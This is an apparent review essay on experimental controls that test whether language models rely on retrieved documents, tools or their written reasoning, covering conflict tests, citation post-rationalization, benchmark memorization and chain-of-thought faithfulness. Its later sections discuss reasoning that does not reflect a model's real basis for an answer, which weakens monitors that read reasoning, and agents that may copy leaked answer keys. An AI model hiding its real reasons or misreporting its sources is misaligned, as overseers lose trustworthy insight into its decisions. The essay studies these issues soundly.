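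A test of grounding needs the first kind. On SQuAD questions whose answers were not in the training text, models of 2.2 billion parameters got 57–61% right when given the original paragraph, counting any answer that contained the reference answer as right. When a judge model graded the answers, the figure was 70–74%. SQuAD questions are easier than Pandey's because people wrote them from the paragraphs, but the result makes it hard to believe that models under 7B generally can't use an answer they are given.

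The same models did better on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the training text, even though they had the paragraph in both cases. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that memory and documents complement each other. For the best model, though, the gap was 11 points by string matching and only 4 by the judge's scores. The two groups also contain different questions, so one may just be easier.

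### When the passage contradicts memory

When a model correctly answers a known question, the split gives little evidence of whether it used the passage. If the passage agrees with the model's memory, either source would be enough to produce the answer. Knowledge-conflict tests avoid this problem by using passages that contradict the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, trace their version to Longpre and colleagues, who introduced "entity substitution" for question answering in 2021.

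Abbas and colleagues find a number, typically a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. As in other tests with contradictory material, an answer with the false number suggests that the model used the passages, while an answer with the original number suggests that it relied on memory. They discard answers that contain neither number, about a fifth of the total.

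The experiment tested five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions each. The smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) answered from memory rather than from the passages in 1.2% of the decided cases, compared with 13.3% for the largest (14 billion) and 15.7% for Llama. The experiment also tested whether the 7B Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages.

| | Followed the edited passage | Kept the original number |
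|---|---|---|
| Could produce it closed-book | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

The model was less likely to follow the edited passage when it could give the original number without the passage, but even then it followed the edit 87% of the time. A correct closed-book answer therefore doesn't reliably show that the model answered from memory when it had the passage.

Deleting the passages is also a weak test of where a single answer came from. Abbas and colleagues removed all the passages, measured how much less likely each answer became, and tested whether the size of the drop showed if the answer had come from memory or from the passages. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest this is because deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas an edited passage forces the model to choose between answers.

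However, the result of a conflict test depends on how implausible the edit is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the 7B model answered from memory 4.6% of the time. The rate rose to 8.2% for their usual edit of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model that answers from memory when a passage places a recent event in the nineteenth century might well have relied on an accurate passage.

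The edits also have to be complete. An early version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that took the year from the title then appeared to answer from memory. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates of memory use.

In about a quarter of its records, the 14B model gave the number in the passage, added the one it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. Llama did this five times, and the smaller Qwen models did it once in total. Today's leading models are far more capable, so they may do it routinely. This would be good behavior in a real system, but it makes the source of the answer hard to identify.

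In some experiments, the conflict is between two documents, and the model's memory is only a possible confounder. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of documents with incompatible answers, such as one saying that Ireland became independent in 1922 and another saying 1985. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the disagreement. They found a direction in its activations that showed which document it was answering from. Before any intervention, 51.5% of the answers came from the second document. Pushing the activations along this direction raised the share to 74.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them along a random direction had almost no effect.

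To check whether the model could have remembered one of the two answers, Assefa and Cho asked it 1,386 of the questions closed-book. It gave neither answer to 1,131 of them (82%), the correct answer to 175, and the false answer to 34. Its responses to the other 46 were ambiguous.

They then repeated some of the analysis on the unknown questions alone, and the internal signal was still stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed. The researchers had also tried to make the model disclose the conflict in cases where it had failed to do so despite being told to in the prompt. Their strongest intervention worked in 58 of 141 such cases (41%), and in 46 of the 109 where the answer was unknown (42%). Memory therefore seems to explain little or none of the intervention's effect. The figures for switching between documents don't separate known from unknown questions.

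Assefa and Cho call the closed-book run a "recall proxy", not proof that the model lacked the knowledge. The check worked well partly because the model was small. A frontier model would probably leave fewer unknown questions for the second analysis.

### Whether the citation came after the answer

Many systems cite a passage for each sentence they write. Readers tend to assume that the passage supports the sentence and that the model based the sentence on it, but a model can answer from memory and then look for a passage to cite. Wallat and colleagues named this post-rationalization in 2025.

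Abbas and colleagues found that their four larger models cited a passage for 89–100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers they took from the passages. The citations for answers from memory were all wrong, because the researchers had replaced the number in every passage.

Developers often check citations with a second model that judges whether the passage supports the sentence. In this experiment, such checkers did no better than chance at identifying answers given from memory. The cited passages contradicted those answers, so the checkers apparently made the more basic error of missing that the numbers were different. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to a model citing passages that agree with its remembered answer. That probably happens in ordinary use, where a checker would find real support, but it can't explain the result here.

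In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words of the answer to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still among the passages.

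Citations moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

The study also included a control without the added words. In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero because removing the words restores the original prompt, for which the model did not cite that passage. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The control rate here was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that the model already cited. With the added words, the model cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time, so this high rate does not show that the words caused the citations.

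The main result shows that some citations follow matching words rather than meaning. It is weaker evidence that the model chose its answer first and looked for a source afterwards. The altered cartoon passage contained part of the answer, so the citation was poor but had some basis.

### Long documents

Tests of long-context models, which can take in whole books or large collections of files, have the same problem. *MGAL* (2026) and *CL-bench* (2026) both tested models with the documents removed. In *MGAL*, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 0.73 with the document to 0.31 without it. Models could still answer some questions that called for common sense or a general knowledge of policy, but they did badly on details, such as whether a text named two obstacles or "many". For *CL-bench*, experts wrote contexts full of new or very obscure information. Without them, GPT-5.1, the best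 model on that benchmark at the time, solved only 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks. A correct answer on CL-bench is therefore much stronger evidence that a model used the text than a correct answer on MGAL.

*Haystack Engineering* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored above zero without context, and treats this as evidence of contamination. But its F1 score gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer, so a wrong answer can score above zero. Scores without context were generally lower on questions that required more reasoning steps, and the paper suggests that contamination affects these questions less. Models also scored lower on them with the documents, so part of the drop is due to difficulty.

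*RECON* (2026) filters out questions that models can answer without the document, much as B-Clean does for questions about images. Three models attempted 1,604 questions closed-book, meaning without the document, and were told to abstain unless confident. The filter flagged any question that at least two of them answered correctly, and removing those left 1,414. *RECON* acknowledges that this filtering makes the same models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions too low to serve as a baseline. A model that wasn't used for filtering would give a fairer baseline.

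A model may also need a long document and still fail to find the relevant part. To measure this, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, adds an oracle run, in which the model gets only the passages that people have marked as relevant, and calculates

(S_context − S_none) / (S_oracle − S_none)

where each S is a score on the same questions. If a model scores 0.10 with no evidence, 0.70 with the marked passages and 0.60 with the whole document, the ratio is 0.83, so it recovered 83% of the possible gain. The ratio means nothing if the marked passages don't improve on the score without evidence. It can also exceed 1, since the whole document may contain useful text that nobody marked. In tests with artificial documents, Xia found that models recovered less of the gain when the evidence was inside a long input than when they received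 it on its own.

### Invented documents and models that remember little

Another approach is to ask about things that no model could have learned in training, even if it memorized parts of the document. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) inserts made-up facts about fictional characters into Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a series of novels about 2 million tokens long.

Monteiro and colleagues had writers produce about 18,000 articles on imaginary people, places and events, and annotators wrote five questions for each. Without the articles, models scored poorly on these questions, whereas removing the documents from TriviaQA had hardly affected their scores. With the documents, models did better on TriviaQA than on the invented material, and one model, Command R+, scored about twice as high. Monteiro and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on memory, although the invented documents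 and their questions may also be harder.

Invented documents stop being new once they are public. The release schedule for this collection ended in June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on all of it. These tests also only measure whether a model can use a document when it can recall nothing relevant from training. With a real document, the model can often recall something relevant, and the conflict tests suggest that this changes its behavior in some cases.

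Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, changed the model instead of the documents it is given. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so a model could learn how sentences work without learning many facts about particular entities. Their software missed 10–13% of the names. For comparison, they trained a second set of models in the same way on the original text.

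On two closed-book tests, where the models were given no passages, the ordinary models scored 11–40% and the models trained on placeholders scored 0.4–3.9%. With passages, the placeholder models did slightly better than the ordinary ones. For example, a placeholder model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 53.8% on SQuAD, and the matching ordinary model scored 47.7%. On real search queries with retrieved passages, the placeholder model scored 44.9% and the ordinary model 35.7%.

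Cohen and colleagues also replace the names in each question before the model sees it, and restore them in the answer. Without a passage, the model might be asked where PERSON1 was born, which can't be answered from memory. The low closed-book scores therefore show that the system as a whole can't answer such questions without documents, but they don't show how few facts the weights contain.

The improvement with passages suggests that remembered facts interfere with reading. Other ways of corrupting the training text, such as masking random words or shuffling the names, helped only slightly. But each placeholder also shows what type of thing it stands for, which may make the answer easier to pick out. The largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 20 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a model people would want to use.

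## Testing whether an agent needs its tools

An agent's tools are harder to test than a document placed in a prompt because the agent chooses what to look up. Suppose an agent runs ten web searches and then correctly names a person. It may have found the name only on the eighth search, or it may have come up with the name at the start and used the searches to check it. The score and the number of searches are the same in both cases.

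A closed-book run shows whether the agent can answer without tools, but not whether the tools led it to its answer. To test that, an experimenter can keep the tools but change what they return, for example by removing every document that supports the answer. To test whether the agent merely confirmed a guess, the experimenter can ask a separate copy of the agent to guess before searching, or check whether the final answer first appears in the agent's own reasoning or in a retrieved page.

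Most users would want an agent to check its guesses. But if a benchmark is meant to measure how well agents find things, and they guess answers from memory, it also partly measures how much they already know. *LiveBrowseComp* investigates how far this has happened.

### Answering with no tools

The researchers ran six models without tools on four benchmarks. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart. GAIA contains tasks for general assistants, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level academic questions. Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, closed-book pass@4 (at least one correct answer in four attempts) ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

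On HLE, Seed 2.0 reached 50.2% without tools, and tools added only 8 points. They added 9 points for Kimi K2.6 and 5.8 for MiniMax M2.5. But models can work out many HLE questions by reasoning, so a high score without tools doesn't mean the model remembered the answers.

The BrowseComp results are more surprising, since the benchmark's questions were meant to require a long search. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%. Their scores with tools are close, but tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

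These gains also limit how much of the searching could have merely confirmed answers the model could give without tools. Tools raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass@4 by 49.4 points, so it must have missed at least 49.4% of the questions in all four closed-book attempts and got them right with tools. That is about 71% of its successes with tools, and the same reasoning gives 39% for MiniMax. The 71% may be somewhat too high, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's closed-book runs had written reasoning switched off. If it reasoned while searching, some of its gain came from the reasoning.

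These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Stronger ones have come out since and probably know more of the answers.

Another experiment seems to contradict these results. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which pairs 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, so that every agent searches the same material. The agent got 4.58% of the questions right without tools, 62.61% with a simple search tool, and 80.12% with their full system. They conclude that the agent must rely on retrieved evidence. But the six models that *LiveBrowseComp* tested closed-book on the same benchmark scored between 19.7% and 44.5%.

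The six models had four attempts at each question, but this can't explain the whole difference. If a model gets 4.58% right in one attempt and its attempts are independent, four attempts can bring it to at most

1 − (1 − 0.0458)⁴ ≈ 17%

The figure would reach 17% only if the model were equally likely to succeed on every question. In practice it is lower because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the same few questions.

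The models were very different. Vuong and colleagues used Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically to search. The six others were much larger, with at least 230 billion parameters each. The prompts may matter too. *LiveBrowseComp* told models in its closed-book prompt to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while Vuong and colleagues asked Tongyi to answer directly. Running one model with both prompts would show how much the wording contributed.

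The conclusion in *CORE* is therefore reasonable for Tongyi, but it doesn't show that memory can't help other models on BrowseComp-Plus. *CORE* reports 94.94% for GPT-5.4 with search but no closed-book score, so we can't tell how much of that result came from searching.

When an agent has several parts, the control matters most for the part that writes the answer. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) studies systems in which some models search and another answers from what they found. To choose the answering model, the researchers ran two candidates without retrieval on 3,869 questions. A DeepSeek model matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of them, and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen so that gains from better searching would be less easily confused with what the answering model already knew. This was a sensible use of the control, but the paper goes too far in taking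 18.58% as confirmation that Qwen's correct answers depend on the evidence, because Qwen answered nearly a fifth of the questions correctly without any.

### Searching when the answer isn't there

*LiveBrowseComp* also includes an evidence-blocked test on BrowseComp-Plus, which labels the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed all of these documents from the search index, leaving only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. Agents could search as usual but couldn't find support for the right answer.

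| Model | Closed-book pass@4 (%) | Blocked search pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't help than with no tool. With the tool, MiniMax must have missed at least 82% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

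The researchers read this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses. In their view, an agent thinks of the right answer, searches for support, finds none and drops the answer. They call the broader pattern Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence.

The result fits that account, but it would also fit agents that were misled by the hard negatives, which BrowseComp-Plus includes because they resemble what a searcher is looking for. An agent might find a plausible but wrong candidate in one of these documents and prefer it to a vague memory. It would then be trusting its documents too much, which is nearly the opposite of depending on what it already knows.

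The prompts also differed: in the closed-book test, models were told to commit to an answer and guess if necessary, while under the default search prompt they were told to cross-check information from several sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Agents that ran out of steps or space were told to answer from what they had gathered. A model following these instructions might well withhold a remembered answer that it couldn't support. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when search finds no support for it, but dropping the answer after many failed searches may be reasonable if the agent was unsure to begin with.

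The agents' wrong answers would help distinguish between these explanations. Answers taken from the hard negatives would suggest distraction. Refusals to answer would suggest that the agent had looked for confirmation and found none, or had obeyed the ban on speculation. A better experiment would use the same prompt to compare four conditions: no tool, a search tool that returns nothing, an index containing only irrelevant documents, and an index containing only hard negatives. If scores fell sharply only with the hard negatives, distraction would be the better explanation.

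Blocked search is a substitution control and a poor substitute for a closed-book run. An experimenter who ran only blocked search would conclude that these models could answer about 6% of the questions without supporting evidence, when they could answer 26%.

### Looking for the guess in the transcript

The third test in *LiveBrowseComp* traces the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries contained information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved text. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. When an agent retrieved a document supporting the answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

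This shows that the agents led their own searches, but not that they knew the answers. A good human researcher also thinks of candidate answers and looks them up, and most turn out to be wrong. The query figures don't measure whether the *final* answer came up in the agent's reasoning before it came up in a document, which is what matters here.

The number of search rounds gives slightly better evidence. On BrowseComp, agents finished a cluster of questions after very few rounds, as we would expect if they already suspected the answer. That cluster largely disappeared on questions about recent events. This evidence would be more convincing if the quick successes were mostly on questions the same model had answered closed-book, and an experimenter who has run both conditions can check this without any further runs.

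Document labels allow a further check. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) explains that BrowseComp-Plus labels documents as "evidence" if they are relevant to the question and as "gold" if they contain enough to derive the answer. If an agent answers correctly without ever retrieving a gold document, it probably answered from memory, though it may have pieced the answer together from several other documents.

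*CORE* tested GPT-5.4 on 57 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, moved to a collection of 553 million web documents. The model answered 68.42% correctly while retrieving only 20.44% of the documents labeled relevant. Vuong and colleagues explain that many documents in this collection state the same facts, so an agent doesn't need to find them all. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 may also have known some of the answers. A closed-book run on the 57 questions would have taken little work and shown how many the model could answer without searching.

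### Questions too recent to remember

Memory can inflate scores on old questions, so one remedy is to ask about events that happened after training. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The question writers started from records of films, games, sports matches, earthquakes, software vulnerabilities and news, and avoided famous events. Reviewers removed any question that could be solved from older sources, or that any of three people solved within 30 minutes.

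Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average about 29.

To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers had people attempt questions from both benchmarks using only web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, although an agent's search engine may cover obscure recent pages less well than older ones.

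If memory caused the drop, scores should have fallen most for the models that knew most. The figures in *LiveBrowseComp* give little support to its suggestion that this happened. MiniMax M2.5 had almost twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1 on BrowseComp-Plus, but its score fell by 32.4 points and GLM 5.1's by 34.1. Across the six models with closed-book scores, the correlation between that score and the drop is only about 0.3, and six models are too few to confirm or rule out a link.

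The paper also reports that old benchmarks no longer reliably predict how models rank on the new one. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. A correlation of 0.74 is still fairly strong, and with 11 models the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such questions in *EvoBrowseComp*. A group of agents searched the web for facts from January 2026 or later and used them to write 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. The final answer always depends on a recent fact, though some clues are older. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of their 12 models on the English questions.

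| Model | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.2 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 2.9 |
| GLM-5 | 39.2 | 1.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Tools clearly accounted for most of the accuracy here. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% of the English questions and 14.0% of the Chinese ones without tools, so a closed-book run is needed even when the questions are recent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-highest score without tools in both languages, well above the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the questions, and perhaps a model is good at guessing the answers it would have chosen itself.

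How much tools help also depends on how many calls the agent is allowed. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded this limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at a lower setting. A small gain from tools may therefore mean that the agent ran out of calls.

Wang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark every year. Each time, they will run the best available models without tools, remove the questions that most of the models answer correctly, and write new ones.

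A closed-book test can't catch contamination that happens during the search. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that come across the benchmark while browsing. They may find only its name or a question's identifier, the wording of a question, or both a question and its answer. An agent that copies a published answer key does need its search tool, so its closed-book score will be low and the tool's contribution large. Someone has to look at the pages the agent visited to find out whether it did any research.

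### Naming the file without seeing the code

Coding agents have tools for opening, searching and running a project's files. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent gets a real problem report (an "issue") from the code-sharing site GitHub and must change the project's code so that it passes certain tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked, taken from 12 Python projects.

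In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, without any files or a list of them, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Some issues mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also reported results for issues without file paths or import statements. For comparison, they collected newer issues from the same projects and issues from seven other popular projects, including PyTorch and pandas. The table shows the range across the ten models, based on the paper's results for each model. The paper's text gives somewhat different ranges for the last two rows.

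| Tasks | All issues | Issues with no file path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Other popular projects | 46–56% | 31–47% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized particular tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects. The second conclusion looks doubtful, since models did about as well on other popular projects as on newer issues from the 12. The drop in performance from older to newer issues in the same projects is better evidence that models memorized tasks, though it could also mean that the newer issues were harder to locate in the code.

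Naming the file doesn't require having seen the issue, either. Even on the other popular projects, models were right about half the time. A programmer who knows a well-organized library can often tell from a description which file is at fault, and that knowledge is useful. The 76% therefore shows that o3 often didn't need the tools to *find* the bug, but not how it managed without them.

Other tests in the paper measure word-for-word recall. In one, models saw the lines of code just before each section that the real fix changed, without a description of the bug, and had to write what came next. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. Some sections may be short enough to guess, and the paper doesn't compare these results with results on newer code. It does make that comparison for a test in which models had to rewrite deleted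 functions. Of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote, 34.9% matched the real solution on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. That gap is hard to explain unless the model had some memory of the solutions.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how memory affects an agent that can read the code, which none of the above measures. They disguised the projects by rewording the issue, renaming files, functions and classes (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. The agent kept all its tools, and the software translated its commands and changes back into the original names.

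| Model | Original project (%) | Disguised project (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so Gemini's larger drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming alone accounted for 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the issue accounted for at most 2. The agents also took more actions on the disguised tasks. One agent took 37 actions to fix a bug in the web framework Django and 217 to produce the same fix on the disguised version. The paper breaks down the extra actions for two of the models, which used more than 80% of them to find their way around the code.

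Renaming may also make the code harder to understand, even for a model that has never seen the project. For example, a class that builds database queries is more confusing with "Ledger" in its name. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 110 issues created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them in both the original and renamed versions, which the researchers take to mean that renaming doesn't make the tasks harder.

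The unchanged score on the new issues is weak evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional loss on the new issues would have been only four or five of 110 tasks, which is easy to miss in a single comparison. The number of actions is more informative. It rose by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones. Confusing names should have slowed the agent down on both, so familiarity with the old projects probably explains much of the difference.

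Before running the agents, Chen and colleagues also revealed each issue to the models piece by piece, without letting them see the code, while experts checked the responses for details that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Every model showed signs of recall in more than 65% of the tasks. This count includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which it might have inferred. In more than 18% of the tasks, the model produced parts of the actual fix or its tests, which it is less likely to have inferred.

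### Calls the agent did not need

An agent may also use a tool for something it could have done unaided. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 environments that mix tasks that need a tool, such as large calculations or questions about obscure facts, with easier versions that don't. They found that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately.

Telling the agents to make fewer calls also suppressed calls they needed. Making them reason first about whether a tool was necessary lowered their accuracy on hard tasks. Sun and colleagues did better with a method based on a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The method cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%, whereas the best alternative with similar accuracy cut calls by 4.2%. This suggests that the activations contain information about whether a tool is needed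 that the agents' choices don't fully reflect. Sun and colleagues go further, concluding that models "already know" when they need a tool but fail to act on it.

A tool call in an agent's transcript is therefore poor evidence that the agent lacked the answer. A closed-book run afterwards can help separate the calls the model needed from those it didn't. If the model reliably answers a question without the tool, it didn't need the call to answer, though the call may still have been a worthwhile check.

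A tool can also affect a model's answer without being used. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) uses 500 paired queries in ten domains to test whether an answer changes when a related but unnecessary tool is available. In one example, a model answers a question correctly with no tool available and incorrectly with one. Removing an agent's tools takes away both the information they return and their descriptions in the prompt. If the descriptions lower accuracy, comparing runs with and without tools will understate how much the returned information helps. An extra run that lists the tools but returns an error for every call would help separate the two effects, although some agents will waste effort retrying.

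Agents can also search too little. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, gives the model's results on 101 open-ended research tasks, each with detailed scoring criteria written by experts. The developers attribute a performance gap to shallow searching and say that the model tends to rely on what it already knows. They could test this by having the model write the same reports without tools and scoring them on the same criteria. If the scores barely fell, the searches were contributing little. The criteria on which scores did fall would show which parts of the reports depended on searching.

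## Testing whether an answer depends on the written reasoning

A model may not need the reasoning it writes before an answer, just as an agent may not need its tools. This matters for safety because developers use that reasoning to monitor their models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehavior than watching actions and outputs alone. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical arrangement in which one model reviews another's actions and reasoning.

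A model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer only if the answer depended on that reasoning. Suppose a model writes three paragraphs about an applicant's income and then rejects a loan. If it would have rejected the loan without writing anything, the real reason may be something the paragraphs don't mention, such as the applicant's address. The same doubt applies when a model writes that it may be in a test.

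### Removing, cutting and corrupting the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the controls that later work builds on. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged about four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

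The simplest control is to remove the reasoning and ask the model for its answer immediately. In a more gradual version, called early answering, the experimenter cuts the reasoning off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and makes the model answer from what is left each time. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half of the reasoning made no difference to it.

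| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Early-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 |
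| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 |

The early-answering score is 0 if every shortened version of the reasoning leads to the same answer as the full version, and it rises as more shortened versions lead to a different answer. The reasoning changed more than 60% of the model's answers on AQuA, but less than 10% on each of the three science sets.

Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest early-answering score. The reasoning often changed the answer, but it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Accuracy alone would have been misleading here, so experimenters testing chains of thought need to compare the answers themselves as well as accuracy.

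Another control keeps the written reasoning but puts a mistake in it. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues used another model to change the 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning. The original model clearly used the changed text when it continued, because it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

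If the answer stays the same after the mistake, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the text or used it and corrected the mistake. A changed answer is also imperfect evidence, because the model rewrites everything after the mistake and might have reached a different answer on a second try anyway. Restarting it from the same point without a mistake would show how often that happens. In this experiment, at least, inserted mistakes and early answering ranked the eight sets almost identically.

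Reasoning might also help because of its length rather than its content. A model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets, even when the dots were as long as the longest chain of thought. They also used a model to reword the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the original wording probably didn't encode hidden information.

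Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, models depended less on reasoning when the sums were easier. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which runs the same tests in different languages, reports that reasoning is more faithful in languages with fewer resources. That would fit the same pattern, since those languages tend to be harder for models.

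### When meaningless text improves the answer

The filler result from 2023 doesn't hold for at least one recent model trained to reason. *Thinking to Recall* replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simpler questions made from templates.

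Simply switching the model into its reasoning mode might explain such a gain, so the researchers also tried writing "Let me think." only once in that mode. This did worse than the repeated version, so the length of the text mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, the benefit increased only until the text reached about 2,000 tokens, and then declined.

One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, but in that reasoning it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the repeated dummy sentence, but answered incorrectly with the single one.

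A no-reasoning control would show that this answer depended, in a sense, on the chain of thought, even though the text didn't reveal where 2018 came from. A no-reasoning run should therefore come with a second run that uses filler text as long as the original reasoning. If accuracy recovers with the filler, the original text may have helped only by giving the model more computation.

The content of the reasoning mattered too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled in its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal, but it succeeded when given a list of the first nine. Dummy text of the same length didn't help. Across both datasets, the model did considerably better with the facts than with dummy text.

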